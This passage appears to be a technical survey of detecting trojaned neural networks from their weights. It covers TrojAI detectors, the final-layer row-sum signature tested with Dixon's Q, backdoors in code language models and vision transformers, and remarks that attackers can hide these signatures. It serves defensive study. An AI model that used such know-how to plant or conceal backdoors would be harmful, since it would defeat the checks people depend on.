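| Image classification, September 2022 | Histograms | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | Histograms | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | Raw weights | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | Histograms | 0.98 | 0.20 |

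The histogram detector scored nearly as well as ICSI's on the first reinforcement-learning round (0.98 against 0.99) but far worse on the PDF round (0.67 against 0.99).

The raw-weight network had to give the same answer however the neurons were ordered, so SRI first worked out what such a function can look like. Take a function of three weights and expand it as a Taylor series up to squares and products of pairs. In general it has 13 coefficients. If the order of the weights must not matter, many of the coefficients have to be equal, and only four are free:

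f = a + b Σ xᵢ + c Σ xᵢ² + d (Σ xᵢ)²

The same four are enough for any number of weights. The formula depends on the weights only through their sum and the sum of their squares, the same quantities needed to compute their mean and standard deviation. Up to this order, then, a network that ignores the positions of the weights can't learn more from them than it could from their mean and standard deviation.

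Permuting hidden units reorders whole rows or columns of a weight matrix, not individual weights. A function that only has to ignore these reorderings can use products such as XXᵀX, where X is the weight matrix. These products depend on how similar the neurons' weights are to each other. SRI's network alternates such products with ordinary learned layers.

On the PDF round, the learned features raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.80. The team didn't try them on any other round because computing them takes too much memory. For a model with ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the intermediate results don't fit on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, but the PDF classifiers have only a few small layers.

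SRI suggests that its detectors' scores were often mediocre because they ignore the order of the layers, which may matter, or because the histograms may be too coarse to capture the signs of a trojan. Layer order can't explain the gap on the PDF round, because the raw-weight network ignored it too, so the histograms seem the more likely cause. But ICSI scored 0.99 on the same round with summary statistics, which usually contain less detail than a 100-bin histogram. If ICSI kept track of which layer each statistic came from, as most such pipelines do, layer order could account for much of the difference between the teams. The classifiers also differed, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

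SRI had more success with histograms of gradients, which show how changing each weight would affect the output on a given input. With triggered inputs, this method reached an AUC of 0.90 on the image round and 0.91 on the PDF round. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger couldn't realistically use it, and it requires running the model. Still, the results suggest that this type of classifier can learn from 100-bin histograms when the signal is strong enough.

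### Many features, few models

A ResNet-50 has 161 learned parameter tensors. Five statistics per tensor give 805 features, and a 100-bin histogram per tensor gives 16,100. Some of these features will appear to identify trojans by chance.

Suppose that none of the features is related to trojans, and that the inspector has 50 clean and 50 trojaned models. A typical feature's AUC will still differ from 0.5 by about 0.06 by chance. If the features are independent, the best of 805 will have an AUC of about 0.70 on these models, and the best of 16,100 about 0.74. With only 12 models of each kind, the best of 805 will come close to 0.9. Real features are correlated, which weakens the effect. But a detector can still combine several features that look useful by chance, separate its training models perfectly, and do no better than guessing on new ones.

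Reese and colleagues saw this pattern on the leaderboard, though not specifically with weight statistics. In round 4, three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets. In the submissions Reese and colleagues examined, scores on the test models were not much better than on the holdout models, so teams don't seem to have tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

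Huster and colleagues find that their method generally needs about 50 training models, although a handful is enough for some architectures. Round 9 had 210 training models, but they covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier. Many of the classifiers performed poorly. The researchers then added the test models, a set three times as large as the training set, to the training data and evaluated on the holdout models. Every classifier had an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. More data clearly helped, but the round remained difficult even with about 90 models per classifier.

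These numbers come from a detector that uses up to 1,000 individual weights, so they are only a rough guide for detectors that use summary statistics. ICSI reached an AUC of 0.95 in round 15, where the 120 training models covered three architectures, or about 40 for each. The number of training models needed probably depends as much on how strong the trojan's traces are as on the number of features.

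An inspector with few models can reduce the number of features before training. In *Trojan AI Detection*, a student project at the University of California San Diego, Armstrong, Hartley and colleagues (2023) flattened each layer and compressed its weights with kernel principal component analysis, which looks for a small number of combinations that capture most of the variation between models. They compressed the result again with a related method and trained gradient-boosted trees on it. The detector classified 84% of models correctly and took two seconds per model, compared with an average of about 400 seconds for the top leaderboard detectors on the same data. Because the compression doesn't use the labels, it is less likely than label-based selection to pick features that match the labels only by chance. However, it can discard a trojan's traces if they account for little of the variation.

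The classifier's settings matter as well. The TrojAI test team took a gradient-boosted ICSI detector from an object-detection round and varied six of its training settings one at a time, with 128 values for each. It retrained the detector every time and ran it on 119 models. Counting an answer as wrong if it fell on the wrong side of 0.5, the error rates across the 128 values were:

| Setting varied | Wrong answers |
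|---|---|
| Number of features each question can choose from | 21% |
| Learning rate | 10% |
| Number of trees | 6% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5% |
| Minimum models needed to ask another question | 1% |
| Minimum models at each end point | 1% |

The test team tried only values within the ranges ICSI had suggested, so even a reasonable-looking choice could make the detector much worse. When adapting this kind of detector to a new population, it makes sense to tune the number of features per question and the learning rate first.

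### Which features carry the signal

An ablation could show which features matter by training the same classifier on the same models with only simple statistics, then only histograms, then only singular values, and comparing the scores. There doesn't seem to be a published ablation of this kind for features computed over whole models. The results from ICSI and SRI are a poor substitute because the teams changed the features and the classifier at the same time.

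Huster and colleagues ran a small test on the ResNet models from round 11, the image-classification round of September 2022. They averaged the Frobenius norms of each model's tensors. The averages for clean and trojaned models overlapped almost completely, although one might expect a trojaned model to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A threshold on the average was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. A random forest given the norm of every tensor separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly, so the pattern of norms across tensors contained some information about the trojans that averaging removed.

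These summaries still captured only a fraction of the information in the weights. SRI's detector trained on histograms had an AUC of 0.68 on round 11, while Huster and colleagues reached 0.99 with a linear classifier on individual weights.

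## Row sums in the final layer

The detectors described so far learn from labelled models which numbers are suspicious, without any theory of why a trojan should change them. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) proposes a single statistic and explains why a trojan should change it. The method adds up the final-layer weights that lead to each class and checks whether one total is unusually large. In its simplest form, it needs no labelled models, and it also identifies the suspected target class.

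### Why the target row should grow

The final layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class. The network multiplies each row by the previous layer's outputs and adds up the products to get that class's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

In ordinary training, an example with features h changes the row of class i by

Δwᵢ = η (yᵢ − pᵢ) h

where η is the learning rate, pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, and yᵢ is 1 if the example has label i and 0 otherwise. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class. Each row therefore gains multiples of the features of its own examples and loses multiples of the features of all the others.

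A poisoned image has the target label but keeps many features of its original class, especially if the trigger is a small patch. If the attacker poisons images from every class, training adds features from every class to the target row. Features are never negative after a ReLU, so these additions can only increase the row's weights.

Suppose a network has four classes, A to D, and four final features. The attacker's target is D, and the trigger adds 2 to the fourth feature.

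| Image | Label | Features |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3, 1, 0, 0 |
| B | B | 0, 3, 0, 0 |
| C | C | 0, 0, 4, 1 |
| D | D | 0, 0, 1, 3 |
| A with trigger | D | 3, 1, 0, 2 |
| B with trigger | D | 0, 3, 0, 2 |
| C with trigger | D | 0, 0, 4, 3 |

All the weights start at zero, so every class has a probability of 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.4, each image adds 0.3 times its features to the row of its label and subtracts 0.1 times its features from the other three rows. One step on all seven images gives these weights:

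| Class | Weights | Row sum | Row sum without the poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, −0.4, −0.9, −1.1 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| B | −0.6, 0.4, −0.9, −1.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |
| C | −0.6, −0.8, 0.7, −0.7 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 2.9 | 5.4 | 0.0 |

The poisoned images raise D's row sum by 5.4 and lower each of the others by 1.8.

After one training step, the network still assigns the clean image of A to class D, with a score of 2.6 against 1.4, and later steps would lower D's weights somewhat to correct that. Three extra clean images of D would also have raised its row sum, to 3.6, without any trojan. So the argument shows which way poisoned images push the weights at first, but it doesn't prove that the target row still has the largest sum at the end of training.

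### Dixon's Q-test

To decide whether the largest row sum is an outlier, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q-test, which chemists use to spot a single bad measurement in a small sample. It divides the gap between the suspected outlier and its nearest neighbour by the range of the whole sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

The sorted row sums in the example are −2.2, −1.8, −1.4 and 5.4. The gap is 5.4 − (−1.4) = 6.8 and the range is 5.4 − (−2.2) = 7.6, so Q is 0.89. For four values, LibreTexts' *Critical Values for Dixon's Q Test* gives a critical value of 0.765 at 90% confidence and 0.829 at 95%, so D is an outlier at both levels. D is not an outlier at 99%, where the critical value in MDWiki's *Dixon's Q test* is 0.926. Without the poisoned images, Q is 0.5. Fields and colleagues use the average weight of each row instead of the sum, which gives the same Q.

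A confidence of 90% means that four values from a single normal distribution would give a result this extreme, at either end, only 10% of the time, which is different from a 90% chance of a trojan. If the row sums of clean models follow a normal distribution, testing only for an unusually large row sum would raise false alarms about half as often.

Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in final-layer weights differs between architectures and datasets. They suggest choosing the threshold from a large set of labelled clean and trojaned models. This improves the test but gives up one of its main advantages, which is that it needs no other models.

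### The first experiments

The largest experiment used 502 clean and 174 trojaned image classifiers from TrojAI, from seven architecture families. The attackers had poisoned between 2% and 50% of the training data. Some triggers were coloured polygons and others were Instagram filters applied to the whole image.

For polygon triggers, a threshold of Q = 0.38 caught 98% of the trojaned models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to 0.492 lowered false positives to 1% and detection to 92%. The paper's introduction gives the 98% figure for trojaned networks in general, but the method did worse on filter triggers. The paper's text reports 98% detection for these with 9% false positives, while its table shows 84% at the same false-positive rate. A poster by Fields and colleagues gives 85%, so the lower figure is probably right.

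The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing the scores of the same models. Fitting one threshold to hundreds of models leaves little room for overfitting, but the best threshold for another population could be quite different. Models with more poisoned training data tended to have a higher Q, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters.

Fields and colleagues also trained 20 clean and 40 trojaned networks on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They varied the target class, the amount of poisoned data, and the trigger's size and position. Q separated the clean and trojaned networks perfectly, but they all had the same architecture. The dataset also helps with the worry that extra clean images could make a class's row stand out, because one class has 210 training images and another has 2,250. The clean models the researchers plotted still had no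 notable outliers, and the target row stood out when the attacker targeted either of these two classes.

A harder test used models from the creators of TrojanNN, an attack that starts from a trained network and designs a trigger to excite particular neurons. The target row was a clear outlier in two face-recognition and two speech-recognition models. In the speech models, the target's average weight had risen and all the others had fallen, as in the four-class example. The test missed a trojan in an age-estimation model. The target row's average weight had risen there too, but it started unusually low and didn't rise enough to stand out. Someone with the original model could have detected the change by comparing the two.

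The researchers found in their adaptive tests that an attacker who knows about the signature can hide it. In the version they measured most closely, hiding it lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points and attack success by one.

### Where the argument needs its assumptions

The mechanism depends on a trigger that works on every class. If the trigger affects only stop signs, the target row only has to respond to the features of stop signs, not those of every other sign, and its sum may not stand out.

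The row-sum test also depends on having a single target class. If class C in the example were a second target with a row sum of 5.0, the gap between the two largest row sums would shrink to 0.4 and Q would fall from 0.89 to 0.05, so neither target would stand out. The same problem arises in an "all-to-all" attack, where the trigger moves every class to the next one, because every row is a target row.

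If the features can be negative, adding them to a row does not necessarily raise its sum. Adding (2, −2), for example, leaves the sum unchanged. Many newer architectures normalize their final features around zero, so the ReLU argument does not apply to them.

Finally, an outlier test needs enough classes. The critical value at 90% confidence is 0.468 for eight classes but 0.941 for three, so with three the target has to be extremely far from the others. With two classes the gap equals the range, so Q is always 1. Having very many classes is less of a problem, but published tables such as *One-sided and Two-sided Critical Values for Dixon's Outlier Test* stop at 30 values. For the 43 traffic signs, an inspector would have to simulate the critical value or set a threshold from labelled models.

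### Retests on more architectures

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the row-average method on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers. The method detected 64% of the trojaned models and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones, even though the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each combination of architecture and dataset. In a similar benchmark in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), it detected 58% of the trojaned models with 16% false positives. The same group ran both tests on similar kinds of model, so the results are not independent.

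The averages hide large differences between architectures. The second paper includes a test with eight different patch triggers, the kind of trigger that suits the method best:

| Architecture | CIFAR-10: caught / false positives | GTSRB: caught / false positives |
|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 100% / 10% | 100% / 0% |
| ResNet-18 | 97% / 0% | 100% / 10% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 59% / 10% | 78% / 5% |
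| VGG-16 | 3% / 0% | 45% / 10% |
| PreactResNet-18 | 0% / 10% | 0% / 10% |

The failure on PreactResNet-18 probably comes from negative features, because this variant of ResNet applies ReLU at the start of each block instead of the end. The method also failed on vision transformers, which normalize their features. Negative features can't explain the VGG-16 results, which depended on the attack. The method caught all 22 VGG-16 models with Adaptive-Patch, an attack designed to make triggered images produce activations similar to those of clean images in the network's inner layers. It caught only 6 of 44 models with LOTUS, which uses different triggers for different groups of images.

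Yu and colleagues explain why the target row doesn't have to grow even when the features are non-negative. Let h be the features of a clean image, δ the change that the trigger makes to them, and b the bias of each class. For the target class t to beat another class j, the network needs

(wₜ − wⱼ)·h + (wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

Training can achieve this by enlarging the target row. It can also raise the target's bias, which the row sum doesn't include, or increase only the few weights that respond to δ and lower others. In one ResNet-18, the target class had an ordinary row of weights but the largest bias.

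Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore combines up to 62 measurements of each class's final-layer weights and bias, including the row average, the L2 norm and the similarity between rows. It caught 97% of the trojaned models in the first benchmark with 1% false positives, taking about a millisecond per model. It also flagged all 120 models with all-to-all trojans. The L2 norm and a closely related measure were the best single indicators on most architectures. However, Yu and colleagues chose the measurements and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 trojaned models with the same architectures and attacks as the test models. When they left out half of the attacks, detection fell by only a point or two on most datasets.

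HTell, the detector in the second paper, feeds random feature vectors into the end of the network and checks whether one class gets too much of the probability. This is closer to the row sum than it may seem. If every feature is a random number between 0 and 1, the average score of a class in a single final layer is

½ Σ wᵢ + b

or half its row sum plus its bias. For networks with negative features, HTell draws the numbers from a normal distribution around zero. The average score is then just the bias, but the scores vary more for a row with a large L2 norm, so the detector can still notice an unusual row. Yu and colleagues report 99% detection with 2% false positives. HTell does run part of the model, so it isn't a purely weight-based method.

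### Language models of code

Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the signature in CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+, which are transformers that read program code. The two tasks were deciding whether a piece of code is vulnerable and deciding whether two pieces do the same thing. The triggers were renamed variables or lines of code that have no effect. On the second task, the trojans worked on at least 97% of triggered inputs.

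For each trojaned model, the researchers plotted the distribution of final-layer weights for the two classes. The target class's curve should have shifted to the right, but it did not visibly shift in any of the 27 models. They then froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier on top, to force the trojan into the part they were examining. The variable-renaming trojan worked on 61–74% of triggered inputs, and the curves still did not separate. This second test is weak because the frozen models were only about 55% accurate on a two-class task, so some of the apparent attack success may be ordinary error.

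Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread a trojan over more weights and that code triggers are subtler than image filters. Another explanation is that the assumptions behind the row-sum argument don't hold here. Features in transformers usually take both signs, so there is no reason to expect positive weight to accumulate. And with only two classes, there are too few rows to estimate normal variation. Comparing the rows with those of clean models would have been a better test.

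The negative result is therefore stronger evidence about this signature than about code models in general. Still, there is some further evidence that trojans in code models are hard to detect. According to the review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a follow-up by the same group found no significant differences between the attention weights and biases of clean and poisoned CodeBERT models. But ICSI's success on TrojAI's question-answering models shows that trojans in language models can leave traces that a trained detector picks up.

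### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector. Each block of the network adds its output to these vectors and to an extra one, called the class token, which collects information from the patches and which the final layer classifies. Because the block outputs are in the same vector space as the final layer's input, an inspector can multiply the final-layer row for a class by the weights of an early block to see how directly that block can push the network towards predicting that class.

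Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, turned this into a detector. Their idea is that a clean network needs many layers to recognize an object, while a trojan may create a shortcut from the trigger to the target class in the first few. For each class i, with final-layer row cᵢ, they compute the products cᵢᵀW for the output weights W of the first n layers. The class's score sᵢ is the number of products whose absolute value exceeds a threshold t. They compare the two highest scores with

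Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest, and they flag a model if Z is above 3. This resembles Dixon's Q, but it divides the gap by the spread of the other classes instead of the full range.

The researchers tested the method on public models with 12 blocks, trained on three image datasets. It easily detected WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, and BPP, which subtly reduces its range of colours. Results for SSBA, which adds faint noise that differs for each image, were often borderline. The method did not work at all on patch triggers such as TrojanNN's. The row-sum test showed the opposite pattern on the TrojAI models, detecting patches more easily than filters.

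Karayalçin and colleagues offer a likely reason in the same paper. They used images with the known trigger to trace how the trojan moves through the network. A subtle change that covers the whole image appears in every patch, so the network can detect it in each patch separately and pass it to the class token early. A trigger in one part of the image tends to reach the class token only in later layers, so a detector that reads early layers misses it.

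The detector takes about a minute per model and needs no images. Its results depend on n and t, and the researchers show Z for many combinations but don't give a false-positive rate for clean models. An inspector would need clean vision transformers to choose n and t. Patch triggers do seem to leave traces elsewhere in these networks, since DFBScanner used only the final layer and caught 97% of trojaned vision transformers in a test that included two patch attacks.

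Comparing weights with output directions also helped detect trojans in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), researchers planted trojans by editing weights directly, then had an AI agent read each model's weights without running the model or seeing the unedited original. The agent flagged every trojaned model and none of the clean ones. Its clues included edited weights that lined up with the output directions of the attacker's chosen words, such as "Safe", and unusually large weights in a few layers whose neighbours looked normal. These trojans were concentrated in small parts of the network, so the result may not carry over to trojans that training has spread across many layers.

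## Using every weight, sorted or in place

Summary statistics and histograms discard the position of every weight. On round 11 of TrojAI, SRI's histograms had an AUC of 0.68, while Huster and colleagues reached 0.99 with a linear classifier on individual weights. A trojan may change weights in particular positions, which a histogram can't show, or it may change the distribution of the weights in ways that SRI's histograms were too coarse to capture. Huster and colleagues tested their classifier on weights left in place and on sorted weights, which keep every value but lose its position. Comparing the two results gives a rough idea of how much of the signal lies in the positions and how much in the distribution.

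### From millions of weights to a thousand

The detector treats every weight as a feature and looks for a weighted sum that is high for trojaned models and low for clean ones. Image and language models can have hundreds of millions of weights, so the detector first has to discard nearly all of them.

It first chooses tensors by training a classifier on each one alone, testing it on held-out training models in several splits, and keeping the 25 tensors with the highest average AUC. Without this step, large tensors could crowd out small ones. Huster and colleagues give the example of a model with a normalization layer of 64 weights and a table of word vectors with 20 million. If the inspector has 50 clean and 50 trojaned models, and the table's weights vary independently and are unrelated to trojans, about 1,000 of them will still have an AUC above 0.73 or below 0.27 by chance. A weight in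 the normalization layer with a genuine AUC of 0.70 would not make the top 1,000.

Next, the detector ranks the single weights in the chosen tensors. For each position k, it uses the weight's value as a score for the whole model, computes the AUC of that score over the training models, and ranks the position by

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

Suppose a weight is 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20 in three trojaned models and 0.08, 0.10 and 0.14 in three clean ones. The trojaned model has the higher value in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89 and σ is 0.39. A weight that is consistently lower in trojaned models is just as useful, so the formula ignores the sign. But a weight that trojans raise in some models and lower in others would have an AUC near 0.5, and the detector would probably discard it.

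The detector keeps the 1,000 weights with the largest σ and fits a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·x + b))

Here x holds the 1,000 weights of one model, c holds a coefficient for each weight, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the model has a trojan. With 1,000 features and only 100 models, the classifier could easily fit chance patterns, so Huster and colleagues penalize large coefficients and choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

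### Subtracting a reference model

Huster and colleagues also preprocess the weights. They divide each tensor by its standard deviation, and if all the models started from the same pretrained network, they subtract that network's weights.

Subtraction can't make the two groups easier to separate by itself. If r holds the reference weights, then

c·(x − r) + b = c·x + (b − c·r)

so a linear classifier can get the same result from the original weights by using a different constant. Subtraction can help if the inspector does it before dividing by the standard deviation. Take a reference tensor with the weights 0.50, −0.30, 0.20 and −0.40. Fine-tuning changes them by 0.01, −0.02, 0 and 0.01 in one model, and by three times as much in another, perhaps because its training ran longer. Dividing each set of changes by its own standard deviation gives 0.82, −1.63, 0 and 0.82 for both models. The classifier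 no longer sees how far each model moved, only in which direction. Dividing the full weights would not have this effect, because their standard deviations are almost the same, at 0.372 and 0.383.

On the TrojAI leaderboard, omitting the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 on round 10 (object detection) and from 0.97 to 0.90 on round 15 (question answering).

### What sorting keeps

To sort a tensor, the detector writes all its weights in one list and arranges them from smallest to largest. The example matrix from earlier becomes

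−0.3, −0.2, −0.1, −0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9

An inspector could use this list to compute any of the basic statistics, or a histogram with any choice of bins. The list contains the same information as a histogram with bins narrow enough to separate every distinct value.

A linear classifier on sorted weights can learn its own summary statistics. Equal coefficients on every entry give the mean. A coefficient of 1 on the last entry and −1 on the first gives the range, and a single nonzero coefficient near the end of the list gives a high quantile. If the detector first divides the tensor by its standard deviation, the last entry measures how extreme the largest weight is compared with the rest, similar to kurtosis.

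Reordering the hidden neurons does not change the sorted list of weights, so the detector can compare models whose neurons are in different orders. But sorting also discards which neuron each weight came from, so a weight of 0.9 looks the same whether its neuron detects stop signs or sky.

### Random starts and shared starts

Huster and colleagues compared the two versions on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and from TrojAI's round 11. The challenge had 250 labelled models for each task. Half of them were trojaned, and all started from random weights. According to Huster and colleagues, the round 11 models started from standard pretrained networks.

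| Starting weights | Task | Architecture | AUC in place | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random | Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Pretrained | Round 11 images | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
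| Pretrained | Round 11 images | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Pretrained | Round 11 images | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights improved detection from chance level to fairly good for digit and traffic-sign networks trained from random initial weights. It made detection worse for networks that started from pretrained weights, though only slightly for MobileNet.

Huster and colleagues attribute both results to whether the neurons line up across models. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, estimate that the number of ways to reorder the hidden units of a ResNet-50 without changing its function has more than 55,000 digits. When models are trained from random starting weights, the same position in a hidden layer therefore usually holds an unrelated weight in each model. Sorting the weights removes the effect of neuron order.

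Fine-tuning seems to leave most neurons in place. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) measured the Euclidean distance between the weights of trained networks. Two networks fine-tuned on clip art from the same pretrained weights were 178 apart, while two trained on it from random starts were 822 apart. On chest X-rays, the two distances were much closer, at 200 and 255. Blending the weights of two fine-tuned networks in different proportions also caused no clear drop in performance, which would be unlikely if many neurons had changed places.

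*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) checked this more directly. It applied the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to separately fine-tuned language models and found that the neurons within each attention head already matched without reordering. If a trojan tends to change the same few connections in models like these, a detector can find them by position, but sorting the weights mixes them with all the others.

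An inspector could also try to align randomly initialized models before reading their weights. Ainsworth and colleagues do this by repeatedly matching neurons with similar weights, one layer at a time, which takes from seconds to a few minutes for a pair of models. Finding the best match across more than two layers is computationally intractable in general, so the method only approximates it. Huster and colleagues tried aligning models, sorting on different combinations of dimensions, and using singular vectors, but none of these reliably beat simple sorting.

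### Sorting on the TrojAI leaderboard

The leaderboard results suggest a different estimate of how much sorting reduces the detector's performance. Huster and colleagues submitted several versions of the detector to six rounds, and the table shows their AUCs.

| Round | Task | In place, with subtraction | Sorted, with subtraction | In place, no subtraction | Sorted, no subtraction | Best competitor |
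|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

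The main version, in place with subtraction, had an AUC between 0.89 and 1.00 on five of the six rounds. Huster and colleagues achieved this with the same method in every round, while competing teams generally adapted theirs. The predicted probabilities were less reliable. In round 16, their cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than always predicting 0.5.

Without subtraction, sorting changed the AUC by at most 0.02 on any round. With subtraction, sorting made a large difference only on question answering, where it lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. This loss depended on the preprocessing. Another sorted version scored 0.95 after dividing all of a model's weights by one standard deviation instead of treating each tensor separately.

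The leaderboard scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier comparison on round 11. Sorting lowered the AUC there to 0.94, 0.80 and 0.81 for the three architectures, yet the sorted detector scored 0.99 on the leaderboard. If the architectures were equally common, the combined AUC could be at most about 0.95, even if the detector ranked every pair of models with different architectures correctly. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the test models or the strength of the penalty. Sorting the weights of fine-tuned models could therefore lower the AUC by anywhere from almost nothing to 0.2.

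These results suggest that losing the weights' positions was not the main reason for SRI's AUC of 0.68 on round 11. The sorted detector scored 0.98 without subtraction, and its input contained no more information about where a weight sat within its tensor than SRI's histograms did. But its input did show which tensor each value came from and described the distribution in much finer detail, so at least one of these differences probably matters a great deal.

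The overall size of the weights seems to matter less. The random forest on Frobenius norms classified only 64% of the round's ResNet models correctly. The linear detector still worked very well on tensors divided by their standard deviations, although this division removes nearly all information about a tensor's norm when its weights average close to zero.

Alignment doesn't explain every result either. According to Huster and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning models in rounds 14 and 16 started from random weights, but the detector scored 1.00 and 0.89 on them without sorting. It also scored 1.00 on the randomly initialized CIFAR-100 models. One possible reason is that a trojan can shift a whole tensor. If it raises most of the weights slightly, a sum of many weights will rise, whichever neurons they belong to. A network's inputs and outputs also keep a fixed order, so some weights in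 the first and last layers remain partly comparable across models.

It is also not entirely clear whether the TrojAI models started from pretrained weights. Reese and colleagues write that the programme trained models from scratch whenever possible, but elsewhere in the same report they repeat Huster and colleagues' description of models that typically started from pretrained networks. In round 11, subtraction lowered the in-place detector's cross-entropy from 0.23 to 0.10. This supports the second description, because such a drop would be surprising if the models had no common starting point.

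### New triggers and the round 13 failure

A detector that reads individual weights could easily learn the traces of one trigger. To test this, Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks from random starts on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Half of the tests used fully connected networks and half used convolutional ones. One trigger was a small checkerboard, which changes an image little in total, and the other was a watermark, which changes no single pixel by much. The trojans worked on every triggered image. On ordinary images, the trojaned networks were as accurate as the clean ones, so the detector was probably not just recognizing poorly trained models.

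| Architecture | Trigger in training | Trigger in testing | AUC in place | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The sorted detector mostly held up when the trigger changed, so these two very different triggers must affect the distribution of the weights in similar ways. When Huster and colleagues trained and tested the detector on both triggers, it needed only 20 training models to exceed an AUC of 0.95, compared with the roughly 50 they recommend in general. However, the training and test models in each test shared the same task, architecture and presumably training procedure.

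Round 13 was much harder. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* lists 128 training models and 192 test models, trained on several datasets, including artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. None of the versions in the leaderboard table scored above 0.55. Huster and colleagues attribute this to differences between the training and test models, including their triggers. Another possible reason is that the models had spare capacity, since unused weights may make a trojan easier to hide. In *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) told competitors that these models had more spare capacity than detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

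The main version's cross-entropy of 1.14 suggests that the mismatch played a large part. A value that high means the detector made confident mistakes. If the trojans had left no visible trace in the training models, cross-validation should have favoured a strong penalty and answers close to 0.5, giving a cross-entropy of about 0.69. The detector had probably learned a pattern in the training models that did not hold for the test models.

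ICSI's weight statistics had an AUC of 0.75 on the same round, so a coarser description of the weights may have transferred better. The best competitor scored 0.93. According to Huster and colleagues, it used a form of trigger inversion and was the only one above 0.8. SRI had access to triggered inputs, but its histograms of gradients, which had worked well on earlier rounds, scored 0.51. The team suggests that the inputs may not have activated the trojans, or that the round's varied triggers left inconsistent traces.

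### Factorizing the weights

*Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (Hossain and Oates, 2022) combines weights instead of selecting them, compressing each layer into 2,000 numbers that are each a random weighted sum of the layer's weights. A model with 30 layers becomes a table of 30 rows and 2,000 columns, which the method then reduces to ten rows that preserve 90% of the variance.

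The next step, independent vector analysis, is a common tool in research on brain scans, where it can find patterns of activity that several people share. Here each model takes the place of a person. The method writes model k's table as

Xₖ = AₖSₖ

where the rows of Sₖ are underlying patterns and Aₖ describes how they combine to produce the table. It chooses patterns that are as independent as possible within each model but related to the corresponding patterns in other models. A random forest then classifies the model from Sₖ.

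The detector had an AUC of 0.91 on 50 handwritten-digit networks, after training on 400 others, and 0.89 on 144 object detectors from TrojAI's round 10. A follow-up, *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (Hossain and Oates, 2024), added the patterns from two related factorization methods. This raised the AUCs to 0.98 and 0.97, and the combined detector scored 0.96 on the image classifiers from TrojAI's first round.

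The digit result is surprising because a random sum depends on the order of the weights, and Huster and colleagues' unsorted detector scored only 0.54 on digit networks. But the two sets of models were quite different. Every trojaned network in Hossain and Oates's set had the same trigger, a white square in the same corner of the image that turned a 0 into a 9. The output neurons for 0 and 9 are in the same place in every network, so the trojans may have changed the weights in unusually consistent ways. Testing the detector on networks with other triggers and target classes would show how much it relies on that consistency.

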